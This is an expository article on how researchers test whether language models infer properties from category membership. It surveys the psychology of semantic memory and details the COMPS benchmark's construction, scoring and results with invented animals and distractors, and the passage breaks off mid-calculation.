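# Tests of property inheritance in language models

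## What property inheritance is and how category knowledge could be organised

Property inheritance is the inference that something has a property because it belongs to a category with that property. Somebody who knows only that Luna is a cat will assume that she can meow, has a tail and is a mammal. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) uses this example to introduce a set of test sentences for language models, which are computer systems trained on large amounts of text to predict words. Psychologists had by then studied the inference in people for half a century, and most of the vocabulary and most of the rival explanations come from their work.

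This inference greatly reduces how much a person has to learn. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic remark in *Semantic Memory Redux* that somebody who had to learn separately that Scottish terriers breathe, have skin and have livers might never start learning about Airedales. Somebody who knows that terriers are animals can infer all of these facts. Testing whether a language model makes the same inference is harder than it looks, because a model can give the right answers without it.

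### The inference, and how it goes wrong or only seems to go right

Written out in full, the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Mammals have lungs.
2. A whale is a mammal.
3. So a whale has lungs.

The more general concept (mammal) is the category, and the more specific one (whale) is the member. The terms are relative, because whales are also a category that includes killer whales. The second premise states that the member belongs to the category. Much of the literature calls this relation IS-A, or hypernymy, and calls the general word ("mammal") the hypernym of the specific one ("whale").

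Suppose a model answers that whales do not have lungs. It may not have reliably learned that mammals have lungs, or it may treat whales as fish rather than mammals. It may also answer direct questions about both premises correctly but fail to combine them. Only this last case is strictly a failure of inheritance, and a tester cannot identify it from the model's conclusion alone.

A right answer is no easier to interpret. The sentence "whales have lungs" must occur in a great many children's books, and a model may simply reproduce it. Even without that sentence, the word "whale" keeps company in ordinary text with "breathe", "air" and "surface", so that a loose association between words could be enough to favour "lungs". Or the model's internal representation of whales may resemble its representations of dolphins and seals closely enough to carry the property across. The fact that whales are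 mammals does no work in any of these cases. (Similarity is an unsafe guide here in any case, since whales also look a good deal like sharks.)

Testers have a few ways to guard against these shortcuts. The most common is to use a nonce word, an invented word that the model has little or no prior knowledge of. If a model favours "a wug has lungs" after "A wug is a whale", it is unlikely to be repeating a sentence from its training text. But it could still be relying on the association between "whale" and "lungs", because "whale" appears a few words earlier. A tester may therefore add a distractor, a sentence linking a second invented word to a concept that lacks the property, such as "A dax is a shark." With both animals in the text, the model has to keep track of which invented word goes with which animal.

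The property can be invented instead of the category member. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, ask models whether corgis are daxable, given that dogs are. Here the tester states the property, and the model must have learned in training that corgis are dogs. When the member is invented, the tester states its category, and the model must have learned the category's properties. A model could therefore fail one kind of test and pass the other.

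The two-premise analysis gives two ways to measure success. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's preference matches the facts. Self-consistency is the share on which the model's inference follows from its own base knowledge, meaning its preference on the direct statement before the inheritance test. For example, a model might wrongly favour "a shark has lungs" and then, when told that a dax is a shark, favour "a dax has lungs". This item counts against its accuracy but towards its self-consistency, because the inference follows from the model's mistaken base knowledge.

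Property inheritance extends a property only from a category to its members. It is narrower than property induction, which covers any extension of a property from one concept to another based on their relatedness. For example, extending a property from sparrows to robins is induction but not inheritance, because both are members of the same category and robins are not a kind of sparrow.

### How a language model gives an answer

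A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and most of the tests work by comparing these probabilities. Autoregressive models, such as those of the GPT family, predict each next word from the words before it. (Strictly they predict tokens, which may be parts of words.) The probability of a longer phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given everything to its left, so the logarithms add up:

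log p(has lungs | A wug is a whale. Therefore, a wug)
= log p(has | A wug is a whale. Therefore, a wug)
+ log p(lungs | A wug is a whale. Therefore, a wug has)

Masked models, such as BERT, learn to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it and do not directly give the probability of a phrase. Misra and colleagues instead use a pseudo-log-likelihood, computed by hiding the words one at a time and adding up the log-probabilities of the correct words.

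A single probability means little without another to compare it with, so testers use minimal pairs. These are two sentences that differ in one element, such as "a whale has lungs" and "a shark has lungs", and a competent model should assign a higher probability to one of them. In a made-up example, a model that gives "has lungs" a probability of 0.002 after "a whale" and 0.0005 after "a shark" passes, although it would hardly ever write either sentence unprompted. A pass shows only a relative preference, which is weaker evidence than a person's assertion and depends heavily on which wrong alternative the tester chose. With models that follow instructions, testers can ask a question and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This is closer to an assertion, but the result then depends on how the question is worded.

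### Properties that hold only by default

Lungs are an easy case because all mammals have them. Many properties that people ascribe to categories have exceptions. Penguins, for example, are birds that cannot fly. "Birds can fly" is still true as people ordinarily mean it, so the first premise of the inference is often a default, which holds for a member unless something more specific overrides it. Murphy and colleagues trace the idea of a default hierarchy, in which lower branches can hold exceptions to higher ones, to the computer scientist Ross Quillian in 1968.

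Defaults complicate the scoring because a model should not apply them without exception. It is right not to extend flight to penguins, for example. For a new category member with no known peculiarities, the model should apply the default, but with some reserve. Murphy and colleagues imagine a friend who has acquired a new kind of dog, a muffelet. They say one can infer that muffelets have four legs and breathe, and that they "probably" bark, a qualification that seems correct.

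The problem is worse for invented properties, because no fact settles whether a property like being daxable is universal or a default. Someone told that birds are daxable might reasonably be surer about robins than about penguins, and the psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people do reason in this graded way. A test that marks every such hesitation as an error assumes that the property is universal, which may be reasonable for having a hormone but is much less obviously so for having an ability.

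### Collins and Quillian's hierarchy

The best-known account of how memory could support inheritance began as an engineering problem. Quillian wanted a program that could understand ordinary text, which meant storing a large amount of general knowledge without wasting space. Alan Collins, a cognitive psychologist, thought human memory might work the same way, and in 1969 the two published the idea as a psychological theory. Murphy and colleagues found much the same illustration of the theory in nearly all the cognition textbooks they examined, which dated from 1972 to 2010.

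In the theory, concepts are nodes in a network. Membership links run up from robin to bird and from bird to animal, and property links attach "has wings" to bird and "can eat" to animal. Each property appears only once, at the most general node it applies to, a principle called cognitive economy. To decide whether a robin can eat, the search starts with the properties at the robin node. If none of them match, it moves up one level at a time until it finds a match.

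This structure can also handle exceptions. The fact that ostriches do not fly is stored at the ostrich node, so a search that starts there finds it before reaching the general fact that birds fly. New members need no extra mechanism. In an example from Baylor University's student manual *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, someone who has just learned that an oxynotel is a bird can follow the new link upwards and conclude that it flies.

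The evidence came from how quickly people judged short sentences true or false by pressing one of two buttons. If the search takes time at each level, then "a shark can bite" should be quickest to confirm, because that property is stored with the shark. "A shark can swim" should take longer, since swimming is stored with fish in general, and "a shark can eat" longer still. According to Baylor University, each level added about 75 milliseconds, for sentences about both properties and membership. The theory covered only true sentences, because Collins and Quillian thought that people could reject a false one, such as "a shark plays basketball", in too many ways for anyone to predict the time.

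The main objection is that the sentences differed in more than the number of levels. People hear about sharks biting far more often than about sharks eating, and they might confirm a familiar pairing quickly however memory stores it. Later studies often failed to find the distance effect, or found effects that the theory did not predict. In 1974, Smith, Shoben and Rips proposed a rival theory without a hierarchy, in which each concept has a list of features. People decide whether an Airedale is an animal by checking whether its features include those common to animals, and the number of levels between the two makes no difference.

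In four experiments, Murphy and colleagues tried to remove the confounds by teaching people unfamiliar categories. Familiar material causes the same problem in tests of language models, and researchers often use the same remedy.

- In the first, people studied coloured shapes whose features formed a hidden hierarchy, and then judged sentences such as "All pink things are empty". Questions about the more general features took longer. Murphy and colleagues think that people were recalling individual shapes and checking them, and there were more shapes to check.
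- In the second, people learned nested categories of artificial bugs, and in the third a tree diagram of invented category names. Both experiments showed the reverse of the predicted effect: the further apart two categories stood, the faster and more accurate the judgement.
- In the fourth, 22 students memorised 16 bare sentences of the form "All PIMs are BOTs". They then judged sentences that spanned one, two or three links. Here the distance effect appeared at last, with mean times for true sentences of 3.3, 5.3 and 6.9 seconds. Accuracy fell from 87% on the sentences they had learned to 67% and 69% on those they had to infer.

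People can evidently store links between categories and follow them, but in these experiments they did so only when they had nothing else to go on, and they were slow and rather unreliable. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people infer through a hierarchy only as a fallback, when they can't rely on features, remembered examples or even the left and right sides of a diagram. An hour spent learning nonsense names may not tell us much about a lifetime's knowledge of animals. Still, the result weakens the presumption that knowledge that fits a hierarchy must be stored as one, and there seems to be no reason to presume it of language models if we no longer presume it of people.

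### Four possible organisations

The same options, somewhat adapted, are open for a language model. It helps to separate four of them.

**Shared storage reached through a membership link.** The model stores "can fly" once, with birds, and uses the link from robin to bird to answer questions about robins. Collins and Quillian's network is the classic example. A neural network can work this way without containing anything that looks like a node, as long as its answers about robins and sparrows depend on the same stored material, so that changing that material changes both.

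With **separate storage for each member**, the model learns "robins fly" from some texts and "sparrows fly" from others, and keeps each fact with its own subject. "Birds fly" is stored the same way, as one more entry. This wastes memory, but that may be acceptable. Murphy and colleagues suggest that, for people, redundant storage could give better overall performance if memory is plentiful and processing time is valuable.

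**Similarity between distributed representations.** A distributed representation is a pattern of activity over many units, none of which stands for the concept alone. Similar patterns produce similar outputs, so what the network has learned about sparrows and thrushes also applies to robins, without the network following a link between concepts. Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, credit the idea to Geoffrey Hinton's 1981 model of semantic memory, the earliest they know of in which inheritance worked this way. Hinton had to design the patterns by hand. Backpropagation, a training method of the mid-1980s that adjusts the connections to reduce errors, later allowed networks to learn such patterns.

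Rogers and McClelland's network has input units for objects and output units for features and names, but no unit for the concept of a canary. A robin activates the name "bird" and the properties of birds strongly, and a penguin activates them weakly. Murphy and colleagues point out the odd consequence that such a network could identify a penguin as an animal more readily than as a bird, if penguins share more with the typical animal than with the typical bird.

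**Sound storage with unreliable use in context.** The model has stored the knowledge it needs but does not reliably apply it to the text it is given. It answers direct questions about both premises correctly, and may also draw the conclusion in a simple setting, but fails when a sentence is added or the order changes. Misra and colleagues found failures of roughly this kind when they added distractors. Because this is a claim about use, it can be true together with any of the other three. It is listed separately because it can produce the same poor scores as defective storage.

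The table shows what each organisation predicts in its pure form. The last column covers cases where someone changes the model's stored information about a category, for instance by training it further on a new fact about birds, and then asks about a member of that category, such as robins.

| Organisation | Familiar members | New members | Distractors | Similar non-members | Changed category facts |
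|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage, reached through a membership link | Right for all members alike, exceptions aside | Right as soon as the text states the link | Little effect, since only the member's own link matters | Do not receive the property | Reach every member that has no exception of its own |
| Separate storage for each member | Right where the training text covered the member, patchy elsewhere | No basis for an answer, though word association may imitate one | Scores fall to about chance once association no longer helps | Do not receive the property | Stay with the category, while members keep their old properties |
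| Similarity between distributed representations | Stronger for typical members than for atypical ones | Right so far as the text makes the new word's representation resemble the known concept's | Errors where the representations of the two new words blend | Receive the property too, in proportion to the resemblance | Spread by degrees to whatever resembles the category, member or not |
| Sound storage, unreliable use | Right on direct questions | Right in simple contexts | Many errors, which vary with wording and order | No steady pattern | Reach members under some wordings and not others |

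### Why one behavioural test cannot decide between them

The column for familiar members is almost useless on its own, because a model that knows robins fly could have any of the four organisations. Unfortunately, questions about well-known animals are the easiest to write. The other columns distinguish better between the organisations, but the results in each can still be interpreted in more than one way.

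If an attempt to change a fact about birds in a model does not affect its answers about robins, the model may store the facts about each separately. It may instead store the fact once, for all birds, but not use the link from robin to bird under the tester's wording. The attempt may also have left the stored fact about birds unchanged and only made the model more likely to produce one particular sentence. Similarly, if a model extends an invented property to robins more readily than to penguins, it may be relying on similarity, or it may have a hierarchy in which the link from penguin to bird is weak because the training text seldom calls a penguin a bird. Murphy and colleagues describe the general difficulty in their discussion of human memory, where they say that questions about how a mind stores something and how it retrieves it cannot be answered independently. Behaviour depends on both,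 so almost any theory of storage can be made to fit the results with a suitable assumption about retrieval.

A second difficulty is that category membership and similarity usually go together. Robins are birds and also resemble other birds, so a test made of robins and chairs will give the same result whichever of the two a model relies on. Separating them requires non-members that resemble the category more than some members do. One similarity measure that Rodriguez and colleagues use is derived from people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. On this measure, a bee scores 0.92 for similarity to birds and a penguin only 0.82. A model that relied only on this kind of similarity would extend a new property of birds to bees before penguins. Few tests include enough pairs like this for an average score to reveal such reliance.

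A model may also store some properties directly and infer others. Murphy and colleagues suppose that somebody with great experience of killer whales may store the fact that they breathe air, while most people would have to infer that robins do. A language model's training text covers some animals far more than others, so a similar mixture would be unsurprising. On a test that offers a choice between two sentences, an accuracy of 75% could then come from reliable inference on three quarters of the items, or from stored facts on half of them and guesses on the rest, since about half the guesses would be right.

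Reaction times, whatever their value as evidence about people, are not available for language models. A standard language model runs through the same layers for every word it predicts, whether the answer needs two steps or none, so it has no direct counterpart to the extra 75 milliseconds. Models that write out their reasoning before answering do take longer over some questions, but how much they write depends on many other things. However, experimenters can alter a fact stored in a model or overwrite part of its internal activity while it is answering, which they could not do to a person. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that earlier work on inheritance dealt largely with behaviour and so did not establish the mechanism. They combine behavioural tests with interventions that overwrite internal activity.

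Running several tests on the same model can rule out some explanations of how it organises category knowledge, even without examining its internals. If a model applied a new fact about birds to penguins as readily as to robins, but not to bees, and did so across varied wordings and with distractors present, the pattern would be hard to explain without shared storage and a working membership link. Most results so far are less clear-cut.

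## How the COMPS sentence pairs are built and scored

COMPS consists of 49,280 pairs of English sentences and some further sets derived from them. Each pair attributes one property to two concepts, only one of which has it, as in "A zebra has striped patterns" and "A horse has striped patterns". Misra and colleagues, who presented COMPS in 2023 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics, call these pairs COMPS-BASE and use them to measure base knowledge. To test inheritance, they rewrite the pairs about animals to introduce invented members of the animal concepts, with and without distractors, so any weakness in the original pairs carries over to the inheritance tests.

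### Where the properties come from

The COMPS sentence pairs are based on a set of property norms, which are lists of the properties people name when they see a word. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues collected these norms online from 123 native speakers of British English and described them in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (2013). A participant saw a word such as "zebra", chose a relation from a menu ("is", "has", "does", "made of" or something else) and typed in at least five properties. Thirty people did this for each of 638 concepts. The researchers then merged different wordings of the same idea, such as "lives in the sea" and "is marine", and kept every property two or more people had given.

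Such lists record what comes to mind, so they leave out much that is true. In the counts for turtles, before the final cleaning by hand, 23 people wrote that a turtle has a shell, three that it eats and two that it has a head. *Feature2Vec* (2019), which describes a system for predicting the properties of concepts, points out that a predicted property missing from the norms is not necessarily an error.

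Several earlier studies had nevertheless treated every missing property as false. According to Misra and colleagues, "can breathe" appeared for only 6 of the 152 animals, so a test made from the raw lists would have penalised a model for attributing breath to the other 146. They had already repaired the norms for an earlier paper. There, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, suggest that some participants leave out whatever is obvious about a concept while others include it. (They give the figure of 6 in 152 for "has a mouth"; either property makes the point.)

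The repair was to extend the lists by hand for 521 concepts and 3,645 properties. The earlier paper reports 3,735 properties instead, and 23,107 true combinations of a concept and a property. With about 1.9 million possible combinations, some omissions probably remain.

### Choosing a concept that lacks the property

For each property, Misra and colleagues divide the 521 concepts into those that have it and those that lack it. They take up to ten concepts that have the property and match each with four that lack it. Three are the most similar concepts available, each by a different measure, and the fourth is chosen at random. The matches for zebras and "has striped patterns" are as follows.

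| Basis of the choice | Measure of similarity | Contrasting concept | Similarity to zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Closeness in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy | Horse | 0.88 |
| Shared properties | Number of properties that both concepts have, divided by the number that at least one has | Deer | 0.63 |
| Co-occurrence | Closeness of the two words' GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the company words keep in text | Giraffe | 0.75 |
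| Random | None | Bat | – |

The taxonomic measure, Wu-Palmer similarity, is twice the depth of the lowest ancestor that two concepts share, divided by the sum of their depths. For example, two concepts at depth 8 with their lowest common ancestor at depth 7 score 14/16, or about 0.88. The three measures use different scales, so the table does not show that a zebra is more like a giraffe than like a deer.

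COMPS includes close contrasts because random ones are often too easy. One random pair contrasts a bear with a bottle for "can breathe", and a model can get this right just by associating breathing with animals. To rate striped zebras as more likely than striped horses, it must have learned something about zebras in particular. However, even the most similar concept available may not be very similar. In one pair about flying, the co-occurrence method contrasts an owl with a squirrel, with a similarity of 0.62, although a penguin would have been a harder contrast.

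The procedure gives four pairs for each combination of a property and a concept that has it, so the 49,280 pairs come from 12,320 combinations. That averages about 3.4 concepts per property, although the limit is ten. Most properties must therefore belong to only a few concepts each, as stripes do, rather than to a broad category such as mammals. This means COMPS-BASE mainly tests detailed knowledge about particular kinds of things.

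A template then turns each combination into a sentence made up of an article if needed, the concept, and a verb phrase that expresses the property.

### The score

For each sentence, Misra and colleagues compute

score = log p(property phrase | context with the concept)

In "A zebra has striped patterns.", the context is "A zebra" and the property phrase is everything after it, including the full stop. The model passes if the phrase gets a higher score after "A zebra" than after "A horse". Here is the comparison with made-up numbers, leaving out the full stop:

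| Word | Log-probability after "A zebra" | Log-probability after "A horse" |
|---|---|---|
| has | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| striped | −4.1 | −6.9 |
| patterns | −2.3 | −2.4 |
| **Score** | **−8.0** | **−10.8** |

The phrase scores 2.8 higher after "A zebra", so the model passes. With natural logarithms, this difference means the phrase is about 16 times as probable after "A zebra" (e^2.8 ≈ 16). Almost all of the difference comes from "striped", as it should.

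The phrase has to be the same in both sentences because a phrase's probability depends on more than whether it is true. Long phrases and rare words get low probabilities whatever they describe. If a tester compared "has striped patterns" with "has horns" after "A zebra", the false phrase might score higher because it is shorter. When the same phrase follows both concepts, its length and the rarity of its words affect both scores.

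COMPS avoids another distortion by treating the concept as context and leaving its probability out of the score. Suppose the same imaginary model gives the opening "A zebra" a log-probability of −12.0 and the more common "A horse" −9.0. The whole sentences then total −20.0 and −19.8. If these totals were the scores, the model would fail only because people write about horses more often.

For example, GPT-J, the largest model that Misra and colleagues tested on the full set, scores "has hooves" at −3.829 after "A horse" and −4.963 after "A dog", so the phrase is roughly three times as probable after "horse". The item counts as one correct answer, and it would count the same if the ratio were 1.01 or a million, because accuracy doesn't measure the margin.

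Some distortion remains. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, note that such scores depend on irrelevant factors, such as the number of available synonyms, and work best on tightly controlled pairs. But synonyms may compete more with one sentence in a pair than with the other. After "A zebra", a model may put much of its probability on "has stripes" or "is striped", which leaves less for "has striped patterns". After "A horse", those alternatives are unlikely too, so they take less probability away. The model's knowledge of zebras then partly lowers the score of the correct sentence.

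### The substitute score for masked models

For masked models, Misra and colleagues use the pseudo-log-likelihood, which they adapt from Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*. They hide only the tokens of the property phrase, one at a time, so the score is the sum

Σ log p(token | context and all other tokens of the phrase)

In the zebra sentence, the model already has "patterns" as context when it predicts "striped". Because each word helps to predict every other, the sum is not the log-probability of the phrase, whereas for an autoregressive model it would be.

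It still works well for comparing sentences. Salazar and colleagues tried it on BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs that test grammar, and found that the masked models BERT and RoBERTa beat the autoregressive GPT-2 by up to 3.9 percentage points.

The original scoring method inflates the scores of rare words that are not in the model's vocabulary and have to be split into several tokens. For example, BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and "so" is easy to guess when the other two tokens are visible. Kauf and Ivanova correct this by also hiding the later tokens of the same word. They report that minicons, the software library Misra and colleagues used to run their models, followed the original method.

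In COMPS the inflation should not favour either concept, because both sentences of a pair share the phrase. It probably makes the test less sensitive, though, because once most of a word is visible, the model's guess depends little on whether the sentence is about a zebra or a horse. The loss of sensitivity may be modest, judging from BLiMP, where the correction raised the scores of four masked models by 0.2 to 1.3 points. It is still a reason to be cautious about small differences between masked and autoregressive models on COMPS.

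### Pairs compared with other tests

Before COMPS, researchers tested models' knowledge of properties mostly with fill-in-the-blank sentences or trained classifiers. In a fill-in-the-blank test, the model completes a sentence such as "Ravens can ___". Misra and colleagues object that the blank holds a single token, which rules out most phrases, and that many completions are correct. A tester expecting "fly" would mark "sing" wrong, even though the model may also have learned that ravens fly.

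Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, used the same norms in tests of this sort, having models name a concept from a growing list of its properties and produce properties for a given concept. They attribute some of the failures among their examples to shortcomings in how they elicited and scored the answers. A minimal pair avoids this problem by replacing the choice among many correct answers with a choice between a correct and an incorrect one, but testing one property then takes many pairs.

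The usual kind of classifier, often called a probe, is a small program that learns to predict from a model's internal activity whether a concept has a property. Misra and colleagues' main objection to probes is that some properties, such as being an animal, breathing and growing, apply to exactly the same concepts in the norms. Probes for these properties would be trained on identical labels and give identical results, even if the model had learned one property well and the others not at all. A sentence pair states the property in words, so the scores for breathing and growing can differ.

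The same three researchers had used a trained classifier in their earlier paper, which makes the case for pairs less clear-cut. They avoided sentence probabilities in that paper because previous work had shown them to be open to superficial influences. Instead, they trained whole language models to label sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false, then tested them on properties that did not appear in the training sentences. The models reached F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.66 for chance. F1 combines the share of "true" answers that are right with the share of true sentences that the model labels true.

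The COMPS score removes some of those influences, but the synonyms show that it does not remove all of them. Training a classifier also has a drawback, because it changes the model. The training used about 37,000 labelled sentences, so it is difficult to tell how much of the later performance reflects what the model had learned before. However, the trained model can classify a single sentence, whereas a pair shows only a relative preference.

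Pairs like these also do not rule out loose word association, which would be enough to pass the zebra example. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that a test of behaviour alone is correlational. They also discuss the criticism that a bare sentence gives a model no cue to favour true statements, since the model learned to imitate the writing of countless people with different purposes and beliefs. A low score may therefore underestimate what the model could do with instructions or examples.

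### What the models knew

Misra and colleagues ran COMPS-BASE on 22 models, all from 2018 to 2021 and small by later standards. Thirteen were masked models from the ALBERT, BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa families. The other nine were autoregressive models from the GPT-2 family or the research group EleutherAI. The smallest of the 22 had 11 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest, GPT-J, had 6 billion.

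The models did well when the contrasting concept was chosen at random. Even the weakest, EleutherAI's GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, was right in 71% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell by as much as 25 points when the concepts were similar. The best result under any of the three similarity measures was GPT-J's 76%, with contrasts chosen by co-occurrence, which is only five points above the weakest model's score with random contrasts. The choice of similarity measure made little difference, so the difficulty does not seem to be a peculiarity of WordNet or of word statistics. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness with similar concepts in other languages and later models.

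Part of the drop may come from errors in the norms. If the lists wrongly omit a property for some concept, that concept is likely to resemble others that have the property. Choosing the most similar concept listed without the property therefore tends to select these cases, in which the supposedly false sentence is true. A random choice from hundreds of concepts will seldom select one. Misra and colleagues' repairs must have reduced the problem, but it is unclear how many such pairs remain.

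The strictest measure counts a combination such as zebras and striped patterns as correct only if the model passes all four comparisons. Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴). GPT-J again did best, with 53%, so for nearly half of the combinations it scored at least one false sentence above the true one. If the comparisons were independent, GPT-J would pass the three non-random ones together at most 44% of the time, because its accuracy on each was no higher than 76% (0.76³ ≈ 0.44), and adding the random one would lower that further. Its actual result is higher because all four comparisons use the same score for the zebra sentence, so a high score there helps in each one.

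The kind of property mattered as well. These are the highest scores that any model reached on the strict measure:

| Kind of property | Example | Best score on all four comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | is a mammal | 71% |
| Functional | is used to hit nails | 57% |
| Visual | has webbed feet | 50% |
| Encyclopedic | is warm blooded | 48% |
| Other perceptual | makes grunting sounds | 43% |

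Taxonomic properties are membership links, so these models seem to have been more accurate about which category a thing belongs to than about its other properties. For inheritance, this would mean that models are usually more reliable on the premise "a whale is a mammal" than on the premise about lungs. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a contrast for "is a mammal" has to be a non-mammal, such as a shark for a walrus, while a contrast for stripes can be a more similar animal, such as a horse for a zebra.

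Earlier studies had found models much weaker on perceptual properties than on others, and the common explanation was that people seldom write down what everyone can see. The gap is small in COMPS, and Misra and colleagues suspect that incomplete norms had exaggerated it in earlier studies. For instance, "has teeth" was missing for 22 of the 67 concepts it applies to, including the buffalo and the kangaroo.

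Larger models did better in every family except BERT. There, a compressed version with 67 million parameters beat the largest model, which has 345 million, on random contrasts. Misra and colleagues warn against generalizing from these results because they tested only a few models per family and did not compare different stages of training.

The inheritance tests reuse only the animal pairs, with invented members. The 22 models averaged 67.1% on these pairs, slightly below their 68.4% on all pairs, so on average, a model prefers the wrong sentence about the known concept in about a third of them. If it still gives the right answer about an invented member of that concept, it cannot have inferred that answer from its own knowledge of the concept.

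## Inheritance by invented members, with and without a distractor

COMPS has two sets of items about invented animals. COMPS-WUGS introduces one invented animal and then gives it a property: "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." COMPS-WUGS-DIST adds a distractor, such as "A dax is a penguin", before or after the sentence about the wug. On average, the 22 models that Misra and colleagues tested did as well with a wug alone as on direct statements about real animals. With a distractor they did much worse, and their answers depended more on the order of the sentences than on the properties of robins and penguins.

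### One invented animal

Misra and colleagues built COMPS-WUGS from the 13,888 base pairs about animals, which cover 152 animals and 944 properties. The base pair "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly" becomes:

- A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly.
- A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly.

The model passes if it gives "can fly" a higher probability after the text about the robin. The scoring is the same as for the base pairs, but the context is longer.

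Because the word is invented, a model can't be reciting a memorized sentence. But it could still choose correctly by associating "robin" with "fly", since "robin" appears in only one of the two texts, a few words before "fly".

COMPS-WUGS also requires only one step of inference, from robin to wug, so it does not test whether a model extends properties of birds to robins. The text states that a wug is a robin, and the model has to supply the fact that robins fly. It can either recall that fact directly or infer it from a fact about birds. A model that had learned "robins fly" and "sparrows fly" separately, without learning that either is a bird, could get every item right. It could also treat "wug" as another name for a robin and substitute one word for the other.

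The models averaged 68.9% on these items, compared with 67.1% on the base pairs about animals. This is a little odd, since the base pairs test one of the premises of the inference. One possible reason is that "Therefore, a wug" leads a reader to expect a property, while a sentence that begins "A horse" could continue in many ways. GPT-J's score for "has hooves" rose from −3.829 after "A horse" to −2.153 after "A fep is a horse. Therefore, a fep", which makes the phrase about five times as probable (e^1.676 ≈ 5.3). The longer text may simply be a better test of what the model has learned.

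### Adding a distractor

The distractor method comes from Pandia and Ettinger's *Sorting through the noise* (2021). They gave eight models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families short texts such as "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is". They used only items on which every model preferred the right answer, here Paris, to the other capitals in the set. Then they inserted a statement about another person, such as "Rowan lives in Indonesia".

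Just one such statement made the models choose the right capital much less often. Unrelated statements, such as "Rowan drives a car", lowered accuracy only slightly, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the competing candidate.

In COMPS-WUGS-DIST, the competing candidate is a second invented animal, which belongs to the concept that lacks the property. For example, a text may introduce a wug as a robin and then a dax as a penguin. Its two versions differ only in the conclusion:

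- Therefore, a wug can fly.
- Therefore, a dax can fly.

Both versions mention robins and penguins in the same order, so a general association between "robin" and "fly" raises both scores and no longer helps the model choose.

Misra and colleagues tested every item in two orders. In one, the distractor, which is the sentence about the dax, comes between the sentence about the wug and the conclusion. In the other, the distractor comes first.

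| Items | Average accuracy of 22 models | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statements about animals | 67.1% | 2.0 |
| One invented animal | 68.9% | 2.3 |
| Distractor first | 59.2% | 3.9 |
| Distractor in between | 47.2% | 4.5 |

Accuracy fell by 9.7 points when the distractor came first and by 21.7 points when it came in between. In the second case, average accuracy was not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.62).

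The standard errors imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 9 points on the direct statements and 21 points with the distractor in between (4.5 × √22 ≈ 21). Some models must have scored well above chance and others well below it, so not every model was guessing.

### The effect of order

Large autoregressive models scored furthest below chance. In the GPT-2 and EleutherAI families, a distractor placed in between lowered accuracy far more than one placed first, and the drop was greater for larger models. GPT-J scored 23.8%, which is 26.2 points below chance, even though this figure counts only items on which its base answer was right. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so GPT-J must have been relying on some cue that usually pointed to the wrong animal.

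The obvious candidate is recency. Suppose a model always picks the most recent concept, and so gives the property to whichever invented animal the text introduced last. Its score would depend entirely on the order:

| Strategy | Distractor first | Distractor in between | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most recent | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Pick the first | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |
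| Track each animal, with correct base knowledge | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A score from only one order is hard to interpret, because a model could get 80% with the distractor first just by favouring recent words.

Real models presumably do a mixture of these things. As a crude approximation, suppose that a model tracks the animals correctly on a share *t* of the items, picks the most recent on a share *r*, and guesses on the rest. Its expected scores are then:

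distractor first = (1 + t + r) / 2
distractor in between = (1 + t − r) / 2

The difference between the scores gives *r*, and their sum minus one gives *t*. For the averages of 59.2% and 47.2%, *r* is 12% and *t* is about 6%, which leaves more than four fifths of the items to guessing. GPT-J scored 23.8% with the distractor in between, which requires *r* to exceed *t* by about 52 points, so recency would have to determine at least half of its answers. These figures are only illustrative, since the averages combine models that behaved very differently.

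The distractors also hurt the masked models' performance, but Misra and colleagues found no systematic effect of order. They suggest that this is because masked models process text in both directions. That may not be the whole explanation, because Pandia and Ettinger did find an effect of order in masked models. When they asked about the person mentioned last, so that the distractor came earlier, the sharp drop disappeared for every model except the smallest GPT-2.

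Misra and colleagues also tested whether much larger models would do better, using 1,200 pairs from each set and seven versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The largest had 175 billion parameters and got about 91% right with a single invented animal. With a distractor in between, all four of the original GPT-3 models scored below chance. Further training on computer code and human demonstrations did not solve the problem. One of the retrained models scored below chance in both orders, and some others improved when the distractor came first but got worse when it came in between. A stronger preference for recent words would produce this trade-off even if the models were no better at tracking the animals.

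### Inheriting one's own mistakes

Self-consistency differs from accuracy, the measure used so far, when the model's base knowledge is wrong, because a coherent model should apply the same error to the invented members. If it prefers "A penguin can fly" to "A robin can fly", it should conclude that the dax, a penguin, can fly and that the wug, a robin, cannot. On items where its base answer is wrong, a coherent model should score 100% on self-consistency and 0% on accuracy.

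The 22 models were far from this. When their base answer was wrong, they still answered correctly about the invented animal on 41.3% of the items without a distractor, 55.6% with the distractor first and 42.8% with it in between. Misra and colleagues call these successes spurious because the models appeared to lack the knowledge the inference requires.

It helps to compare these figures with accuracy where the base answer was right. A rough estimate follows from the averages. The base answer was right on 67.1% of the items and wrong on 32.9%, so for a single invented animal

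68.9 = 0.671 × x + 0.329 × 41.3

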